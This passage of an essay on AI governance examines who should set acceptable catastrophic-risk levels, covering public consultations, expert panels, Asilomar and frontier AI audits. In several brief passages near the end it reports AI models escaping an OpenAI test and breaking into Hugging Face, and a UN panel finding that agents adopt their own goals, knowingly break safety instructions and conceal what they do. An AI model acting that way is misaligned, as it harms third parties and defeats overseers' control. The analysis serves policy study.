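To choose the final principles, the researchers estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement needed a score of about 0.723. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other agreed, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 and fail, even though more than 80% of participants would support it if the groups were the same size. This stops a majority from overriding a smaller group that strongly disagrees.

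The method still depends on choices that participants didn't make. If 90% of every group supported a statement, it would pass with three groups (0.729) but fail with four (0.656). The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small test model on each constitution. The two performed equally well in mathematics and language, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Anthropic didn't release that model, but TIME reported in 2024 that the company had added one principle from the exercise, on accessibility for people with disabilities, to the rules for the live version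 of Claude.

That changed a product, though the change was small and uncontroversial. The exercise would have been less useful for setting a risk level, because Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Nearly everyone can agree that AI should be both safe and useful and still disagree about how much usefulness to give up for safety.

### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants

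In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow. In its announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), it argued that the public must have strong oversight of the most powerful systems and of decisions to deploy them. But it limited the grants to questions about model behaviour, such as when a chatbot should give medical advice or how it should discuss public figures. OpenAI could test answers to these by modifying a model and comparing versions. It didn't intend the results to be binding, "at least for now", and said that better methods mattered more than the answers themselves.

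OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the ten winning teams learned. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and each winner had to involve at least 500 people. The Collective Dialogues team produced guidelines on several topics, including vaccine information, that over 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. This suggests that careful drafting can lead to agreement on divisive subjects.

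Other findings would complicate setting a risk limit this way. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A developer could hardly plan a months-long training run around a limit that changed every week, so an organiser would have to repeat the question and look for a stable answer. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which could make an online sample more willing to accept risk than the general population.

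The main result inside OpenAI was a new Collective Alignment team, set up to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape the company's models.

### Revising the Model Spec

OpenAI used public input in August 2025 to revise its *Model Spec*, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries for *Collective alignment* (2025). About a third were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

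OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant looked at 5 to 20 of them, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, but didn't review the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the differences involved political, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

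A researcher and an AI model separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The adopted changes included new guidance on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Reviewers also considered dangers that participants had no reason to think about when they compared single answers, such as the possibility that a looser rule could allow mass political manipulation.

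This was a sensible reason not to adopt every popular proposal. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it conceded that such an automated process might not provide enough legitimacy. It published the data, so outsiders can check its interpretation. It has also released CoVal, an experimental dataset about the values behind people's preferences, for other researchers to use.

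The Model Spec addresses catastrophic risk only to a limited extent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the spec contains a few hard rules that users and developers cannot override, including prohibitions on behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe. The separate Preparedness Framework covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. If a model refused 999 out of every 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, the remaining answer would violate the Model Spec, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether that failure rate was low enough for release.

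OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt public proposals on rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. The hard rules on catastrophic harm rank near the top, so participants had the least influence over them.

### Global Dialogues

The Project moved from one-off experiments to a recurring international consultation in February 2025, when it launched Global Dialogues at the AI summit in Paris. Roughly every two months, it asks people around the world for their views and reasons through an AI-assisted interface. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds and more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, but its review of the same year, *Democracy and AI*, reports six rounds and over 10,000 participants.

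The published results mostly concern how people use AI, whether they trust it and what they expect from it. 55% of respondents trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in a round on AI agents, nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that the eighth round asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how to share the wealth that AI creates.

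The Project reports one of the most striking results in two different ways. In its index, 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. In its annual review, 58% agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local representatives. Someone could agree with the second statement and still not trust a chatbot, for instance because a company controls it.

The Project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the findings to question their assumptions and plan evaluations. It has also built Weval, a system that turns public priorities into tests of AI models, and says these tests influenced companies' release planning in 2025. It doesn't name any release that a company delayed or cancelled as a result. It wants several governments and AI companies to be using Global Dialogues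 and Weval in release decisions by 2027. That would give the public more influence than any of the earlier exercises did.

### Who controlled the exercises

Nothing in the questions or results that the organisers published shows that people were asked to choose an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. The 2023 ranking came closest, but it was about which risks to prioritise. The later exercises were mainly about model behaviour and people's experience of AI.

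| Exercise | Who set the question | Who chose the participants | Who published the results | Who decided what to do with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking, 2023 | The Project | The Project | The Project | OpenAI |
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Project | Anthropic and the Project | Anthropic and the Project | Anthropic |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023–24 | OpenAI and the funded teams | The funded teams | OpenAI and the funded teams | OpenAI |
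| Model Spec, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Global Dialogues, since 2025 | The Project, sometimes with partners | The Project | The Project | Companies and governments that use the results |

Whoever writes the question can leave out an option, such as not building a system at all. A company that controls publication could suppress an embarrassing answer. The last column matters most for legitimacy, because a company could give outsiders control of the question, the sample and the report and still be free to ignore what people said.

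Choosing the participants also means deciding whose views count. To join the constitution exercise, people had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Anthropic and the Project added this filter because participants in trials without it submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The filter is defensible for rules about a chatbot, but poor for decisions about catastrophic risk, because people who have never heard of ChatGPT also bear that risk. Organisers who wanted to include them would have to spend more time explaining the subject.

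The Project's independence is a strength, but it is incomplete. Democracy Technologies reports that the Project took no money from OpenAI or Anthropic for the 2023 exercises and kept editorial control. By 2025 its funders included Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and it listed OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners. Huang had left in 2024 to join the team at Anthropic that worked on the public constitution. None of this shows that the results are biased, but an organisation that needs companies to cooperate has a reason to avoid questions they would refuse to answer, which may include what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable.

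### The appearance of consent

*Participation washing* means using a consultation to make a decision look democratic when the participants had no real power over it. OpenAI listed this among the dangers that applicants for its grants should address. Democracy Technologies questioned whether the early exercises would have a meaningful effect, given that companies were under pressure to release products before their competitors. It also pointed out that the exercises fell short of what people usually expect of a citizens' assembly because they were online, focused on Americans and had an uncertain impact.

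Companies can benefit from consultation even if it changes little. In a 2024 talk, *Collective Alignment*, Teddy Lee, a product manager on OpenAI's team of that name, argued that no small group can be trusted to always make the best choices for humanity. He also expected public input to increase trust, help the company sell to local markets and make it less likely that badly behaved models would force legislators to take severe action. A company can sincerely want advice that is also good for business, but because of these commercial benefits, holding a consultation is weak evidence that it intends to share power.

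Siddarth replies to the critics that public input has to go where decisions are made. AI companies were already making important choices, and the Project wanted to influence those choices while also working with governments. She and Huang presented the first assemblies as pilots that could show what was possible, and hoped that companies would one day have to run better ones.

This is a good argument for working with companies, and the accessibility principle shows that an outsider's suggestion can end up in a widely used product. But the argument doesn't address the worry about consent. In their accounts of these exercises, the companies don't mention delaying any release because of public input, and the changes they describe didn't require them to give up much money or speed. OpenAI or Anthropic would be wrong to cite the exercises as evidence that the public accepts the catastrophic risk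 from its models, because nobody asked the participants about that risk.

### What a company would have to promise

For a consultation to constrain a company's risk level, the company would have to make several promises before it knew the answer:

1. An outside organiser will ask people to choose a limit, with a stated probability, severity and period, and will decide what evidence they see. "No acceptable risk" will be one of the options.
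2. The company and the organiser will publish the rule for turning answers into a limit before anyone votes.
3. The company will write the limit into its safety framework and stop training or release if the estimated risk is higher. If participants choose a looser limit than the company's own, the stricter one will stay in force.
4. Somebody outside the company will have the final word on whether the estimate exceeds the limit. Otherwise the company could comply by lowering its estimate.
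5. The company won't loosen the limit without consulting the public again, and the organiser can publish the results and any breach without the company's permission.

The second promise could easily change the limit by a factor of ten. Suppose half the participants are optimistic about AI and half are wary of it. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe is acceptable to 95% of the optimists and 60% of the wary group. A 1-in-100,000 chance is acceptable to 98% and 80%. Under a two-thirds majority rule, the looser limit passes with 77.5% support. The rule that Anthropic and the Project used for the public constitution multiplies the two groups' approval rates, so the looser limit scores 0.57 and fails, while the stricter limit scores 0.78 and passes. A company that could choose between these rules afterwards would have a strong incentive to argue for the majority rule, because it allows the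 looser limit.

A company would find the third promise hardest to make, because it might have to stop while its rivals continued. It could instead promise to adopt the public's limit only once its main competitors did the same. That would be more honest than making a promise it expected to break, but until those competitors agreed, the consultation would have no more power over the company's risk level than OpenAI's "committed audience" arrangement had.

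## Could a panel of experts decide?

Members of a citizens' assembly have to learn what a frontier model can do before deciding how much risk from it they would accept. AI researchers, biologists and security specialists already know much of this, and several expert groups have proposed limits for developers or reviewed the evidence on catastrophic risk. If such a panel could also set the acceptable level of risk, nobody would have to wait for a legislature or organise an assembly.

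### Who experts think should set thresholds

Experts themselves are wary of leaving the decision to any one group. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report the views of 166 experts, whom they questioned in September and October 2024. The survey contained 98 statements about thresholds for computing power, model capabilities and risk. Respondents rated each one from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Five statements concerned who should set thresholds:

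| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Stakeholder panels | 1.08 |

The second row comes close to describing the present arrangement, and respondents clearly disliked it. They preferred a stakeholder panel, which in the survey's example included governments, AI companies, academics, civil society and the people affected. No statement offered a panel of experts alone. Each of the three least popular statements contained the word "solely", so anyone who thought two groups should have a say would have disagreed with all three. The survey gave no rule for settling disputes on a stakeholder panel. If decisions had to be unanimous, for example, every company on the panel would have a veto.

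Respondents wanted thresholds to draw on many sources. They rated input from academic and research institutions at 1.43, from AI companies at 1.12, from the people most affected at 1.04 and from the public at 0.66. Some cautioned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. This concern is fair for capability thresholds, because few people can judge how much a model's skill in virology would help an attacker. It is less convincing for risk thresholds. But the survey covered thresholds in general, so we can't tell whether respondents would have given the public a larger role in choosing the level of risk.

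Respondents mildly supported basing a risk threshold on surveys of the risk that experts consider acceptable (0.63), on limits from other industries (0.61) and on cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about basing it on the risks people seem to accept in everyday life (−0.02). None of the survey's statements included a numerical threshold, so the survey didn't measure how much risk the experts would have accepted.

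The results also suggest that a panel's decisions would depend on who sat on it. Koessler and colleagues' method of deriving capability thresholds from a risk threshold scored 0.70 among respondents outside the private sector and −0.08 among those in it. Respondents seemed aware of the problem, as they gave the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds 1.54, the second-highest rating in the survey.

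The sample has similar limits. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to a network that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Only 116 people completed the survey, and about two-thirds of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada. Schuett and colleagues call the results "suggestive rather than authoritative". They also ran an open consultation on the OECD's AI website, but it drew only 45 participants, many of them specialists, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

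### What 272 experts estimated

A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the risks themselves, in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group.

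The study covered 24 risks, including discrimination, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided a total probability of 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

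Without new safeguards, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and 21% for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. Pragmatic efforts lowered both to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%. These figures cannot be added together, because one disaster could count under several categories.

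Two experts who agreed on the 12% figure could still disagree about whether to go ahead. One might think cures for major diseases would justify the danger, while the other might want to stop all frontier development until the figure was below 0.1%. The study's questions didn't cover AI's benefits or the cost of safeguards, so its results can't show whether 12% is low enough or how much society should spend to reach 6%.

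MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, nonetheless states that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". For mass deaths, this is hard to dispute. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, roughly 200 times the British limit for a transport accident that kills 1,000 people. The study's definition of catastrophe starts at a million deaths. But the definition also includes financial losses above $100 billion, less than the damage Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005, and a 2% yearly chance of another Katrina is a much more ordinary risk. In either case, "intolerable" depends on limits set in other fields. The researchers never asked the 272 experts what they would tolerate, and the full paper describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, "not an objective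 threshold".

Experts on AI are also not necessarily good forecasters. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with strong track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be unusually worried. In the tournament behind Noetel's comparison with aviation, specialists estimated 12% and forecasters about 2%. If a legislature set the limit at 5%, a panel of specialists would find that AI exceeded it, but a panel of forecasters wouldn't. Whoever appointed the panel could therefore largely determine the outcome without changing the limit.

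Participants gave general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies most of the responsibility for addressing the risks, and gave the affected public little. One argued that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks, so making them responsible would misplace accountability. This is a sensible view of who should reduce the risks, but people without that responsibility still have an interest in how much risk is acceptable, just as passengers who don't maintain an aircraft have an interest in how safe it must be.

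### Experts who propose limits

Some experts have gone beyond estimates and proposed limits. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five *red lines*, which Schuett and colleagues define as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards surround them. According to their summary, no AI system should:

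- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

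The agreement was an achievement because it gave scientists in two rival countries a common text that their governments could use. Red lines also avoid having to estimate tiny probabilities. But words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave much of the choice to whoever applies them.

OpenAI's model Astra is an example of how little force the red lines have. It met the highest cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's own policy, so it could presumably cause serious financial losses by hacking on its own, which appears to cross the fourth line. The red line would have ruled the model out, but OpenAI instead added safeguards for release. OpenAI may have been right that safeguards can make such a model safe enough, but the scientists in Beijing had no power to make it justify that view to them.

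In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, make more detailed proposals, with thresholds for eight categories of risk. A model would cross the weapons threshold, for instance, if it were substantially more useful than existing sources, such as the scientific literature, to someone planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. They want generous safety margins because estimates are poor and users can often get around safeguards. For models that anyone can download, they suggest setting the limit well below human expertise, perhaps halfway to it.

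They also warn against judging each new model only by its marginal risk. Suppose a rule allows every release to be 20% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available. After ten such releases, the newest model could be about six times as dangerous as the most dangerous model at the start (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), even though every release complied with the rule.

Raman and colleagues say they don't explicitly draw red lines, and their examples of more precise thresholds use placeholders such as "x%" instead of numbers. They argue that industry cannot set risk tolerances alone, because attitudes to risk differ between institutions and countries. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poor one.

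The paper's account of its drafting shows how much the scope of "intolerable" risk depends on who is consulted. The first draft, from November 2024, covered only capabilities that malicious people could exploit. Revisions after a workshop and written comments added harms such as discrimination and economic disruption. The final version would treat a system as intolerable if it could displace a substantial number of jobs without measures such as a basic income in place. Many people would disagree over that rule because they disagree about economic justice, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

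### Panels that only assess evidence

Governments have also created expert panels, but with a narrower job. After the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the British government commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. Around 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated representatives to advise its writers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report discusses ways to manage risk but doesn't recommend particular policies.

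The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and whose findings don't need UN approval. The panel publishes annual reports, which must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The annual reports exclude military uses of AI, which are one possible route to catastrophe.

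| Group | Who created it | Limits it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists and a nonprofit | Five red lines |
| Raman and colleagues | A university research centre | Thresholds in words for eight categories of risk |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments | None |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly | None |

The groups that propose limits thus do so without authority from governments, which have given some authority only to groups with no mandate to propose a limit. The UN panel would exceed the job the General Assembly gave it if it announced that the world should accept no more than a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. Buchanan and Keohane expect a legitimate institution to roughly follow its own procedures and goals, so the panel might lose some of the standing that made people listen to it.

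Agreement between these groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their memberships overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, joined the Beijing dialogue, and is listed as a respondent to Schuett and colleagues' survey.

The UN panel's independence involved a trade-off. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments help to define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. Those steps give governments a reason to accept the findings, but an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years. In the negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running it and nominating experts, but rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments broadly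 agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

The panel can therefore work quickly. In September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the panel published a brief on the incident. The panel found that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. A government deciding how much risk to accept would need to know this, and might prefer to learn it from a source other than OpenAI.

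### Value choices inside expert judgements

Separating evidence from choice is harder than the panels' mandates suggest. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

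Suppose a panel must declare whether a model is safe to release, and the evidence suggests a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Let *M* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, *B* the harm from blocking a safe one, and *p* the chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing the model has the lower expected harm when *pM* < (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *M*). A panel that considers a wrongful release 99 times as bad as a wrongful block should approve a model only if *p* is below 1%, so it would block this one. A panel that considers it four times as bad should approve any model with *p* below 20%, including this one. Both panels could read the same evidence correctly and present their verdicts as scientific findings.

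The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing that such choices arise well before the final verdict. Her example was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting the doubtful cases as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while leaving them out risks harm to public health. The people who grade a model's answers about pathogens face the same problem when they decide whether a partly correct answer would help an attacker.

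The AI panels have made choices of this kind. The study of 272 experts first defined a catastrophic financial loss as more than $10 billion. It raised the cut-off to $100 billion after a trial run, partly because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change was reasonable, but it would have lowered some of the resulting probabilities of catastrophe. The study's scale also put permanent authoritarian rule on the same level as a million deaths, though the study acknowledges that some people would compare it to 100 million.

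A panel's definitions can matter as much as its numbers. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the UN panel, in trying to define AI neutrally, avoided mentioning the people who develop and train it. He thinks this will make it easier for policymakers to overlook who is accountable. The panel's report does say that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, so it didn't ignore developers. But Salvaggio has a point that a definition can affect policy long after readers have forgotten the report's details.

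Even an accurate summary of the evidence can favour one view of acceptable risk. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Someone who thinks developers should have to prove their models safe would see this as a reason for them to stop, but a person willing to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk would want to know how far the evidence falls short of a guarantee, since science offers no such guarantee for aircraft or vaccines either.

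### Leaving the choice to others

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. In the example above, the panel would report the 5% and leave a legislature to compare the two kinds of mistake. Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must again decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. A panel could run another trial before publishing, for example, but the delay might be dangerous.

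Rudner's point is correct, but how much it matters in practice depends on what the panel reports. If a panel reports a range of 2% to 10%, explains its definitions and shows how other assumptions would change the result, its members' values have much less influence than if it simply declares the model safe. Douglas also holds that values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough but cannot be a reason to believe a claim. Under her rule, a company scientist must not treat the profit from releasing a model as a reason to believe it is safe.

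The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes a role for experts that builds on this division in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An "honest broker" sets out a range of policies and their likely consequences instead of arguing for one. On AI, a panel might publish something like this table, in which all the figures are invented:

| Policy | Yearly chance of a million deaths | Delay to new models |
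|---|---|---|
| No new safeguards | 0.5% to 3% | None |
| Outside testing before every release | 0.2% to 2% | 3 months |
| Pause on larger training runs | 0.05% to 1% | At least 2 years |

A citizens' assembly or parliament could choose from this table without knowing how to test a model. It would also see that the ranges overlap, so the risk under even the strictest policy could be as high as some of the experts' estimates for the loosest.

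The panel would still have some power, because it would decide which policies to include. If it left out a permanent ban, or a subsidy to speed up medical AI, the deciding body might never consider it. That body could reduce this problem by adding policies and asking the panel for new estimates. The panel should also publish dissenting estimates separately, because an average of 1% could mean that every member estimated 1%, or that half estimated 0.1% and the other half 1.9%.

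### Asilomar

The 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California, is the best-known case of scientists setting limits on their own work. It grew out of a letter that the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published in July 1974. They asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as putting new antibiotic-resistance or toxin genes into bacteria, until someone had assessed the hazards. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, though no law required them to.

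About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar the following February to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, that became stricter as the estimated danger increased. They thought some experiments, including those with genes from highly dangerous pathogens, should wait because no available precautions were good enough. Nearly everyone supported the final statement.

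The scientists both estimated the risk and decided how much was acceptable. They judged that the knowledge they hoped to gain was worth a small and uncertain danger to laboratory workers and the public, and their careers depended on the answer. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This helped the participants finish in four days, but it meant they had defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, which they were well qualified to solve.

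A few lawyers took part and journalists attended, but nobody represented laboratory technicians, people living near the laboratories or the wider public. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter arguing that scientists shouldn't regulate the research alone. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the participants for thinking about the consequences of their work but complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, and that they had made public policy in private.

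A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a public body, met the day after the conference ended and began turning the conference's statement into rules. When biologists objected that an early draft was laxer than the Asilomar statement, the committee tightened it, and the NIH held a public hearing before issuing its guidelines in June 1976. The committee consisted almost entirely of scientists at first, but the government later added more members from outside science. The lay review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon asked for safeguards beyond those in the guidelines. From 1978 the NIH gradually relaxed its rules, as evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than many had feared.

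Asilomar is a good precedent for letting experts impose a temporary limit, since the scientists acted sooner than a legislature could have. It is a weaker precedent for letting experts declare the remaining risk acceptable, because the other people exposed to that risk had no say.

AI researchers would also find it harder to maintain such a pause. In 1975, fairly few laboratories could do the work, many relied on public grants, and their leaders knew one another. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing funding, but it could only ask private companies to comply. Companies now train nearly all frontier AI models with their own money, so rules attached to research grants would not apply to most of the developers whose models could cause a catastrophe.

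## Can third-party auditors confer legitimacy, or only check compliance?

Citizens and scientists outside an AI company cannot see whether it keeps its promises. A third-party auditor can, because it uses non-public information to check the company's claims and practices, much as an accounting firm checks a company's books. An accountant's clean opinion means that the accounts give a fair picture of the company's finances, not that the company takes a sensible amount of risk. An AI audit has the same limitation unless somebody gives the auditor a level of risk to check against, or lets the auditor choose one.

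### What a frontier AI audit involves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the auditor's job. It proposes that auditors verify what developers claim about safety and security, and compare developers' systems and practices with relevant standards. Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits, and several of his 47 co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, so the paper partly reflects how people in a young profession think it should develop.

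The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage before its release. For instance, models escaped from one of OpenAI's tests and broke into Hugging Face.

Auditors would need access to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff and data on how the company allocates its computing power. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable verdict, and observe a waiting period when staff move between auditor and developer. Findings would lapse when the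 conditions they were based on changed, which might happen within days.

The amount of trust an audit deserves depends on how much the auditor had to take the company's word for. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | Best current practice, and their proposed baseline |
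| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and assesses risk across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions on trust and examines more systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The two missing levels make a strict risk limit hard to enforce. Suppose an auditor calculates from a company's data that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a year, but there is a 1% chance that the company has withheld data that would put the risk at 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 9,000 (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011), eleven times the auditor's figure. Until auditors can rule out deception, they can't credibly certify very small risks.

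### Who supplies the standard

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a company's conduct with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. Neither the main developers' policies nor current laws set a maximum probability of catastrophe. So an auditor can establish that a company ran its tests and installed its safeguards, but has no agreed limit to compare the remaining risk against. If a legislature set a limit of 1 in 100,000, auditors could start checking whether companies met it, though the difficulty just described would remain.

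A clean audit could mislead people into thinking that the public has approved a risk limit the company chose itself. Suppose a developer promises to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100, and an honest auditor estimates the risk at 1 in 200 and reports that the company has kept its promise. Most people would hear that the company had passed a safety audit, but few would learn what the limit was, and they might find it appalling. The audit would make the company seem more legitimate without giving it any more right to set the limit.

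Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" rather than claiming that auditors can authorise themselves. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, turned out to have approved misleading accounts. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its legitimacy would come from the government's final approval of its standards.

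### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* now requires outside review of some risk reports. A report must be reviewed if it covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions would prevent a reader from judging the overall risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic therefore decides whether the first condition is met. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the second is met.

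Reviewers receive an almost complete report and have 30 days to comment on its evidence, its reasoning and the fairness of the redactions. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies' goodwill. They can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve its choice of reviewers and to request a review even when the policy doesn't require one, so executives can no longer pick a friendly reviewer by themselves. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance, the public doesn't choose its members, and a review it requests may stay private. Roughly once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass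 it while running a large risk.

External reviewers can assess a company's reasoning as well as its compliance with procedures. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the argument inadequate. It thought a staff survey Anthropic cited was too small and too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

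This work was useful and put pressure on Anthropic to correct the report. But the dispute was about how well the evidence supported the words "very low". A reviewer can settle that without asking how low the risk should be, or whether people outside the company would accept it.

### METR's study of research at Anthropic

Later in the year, METR looked much more closely at the company to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held around fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

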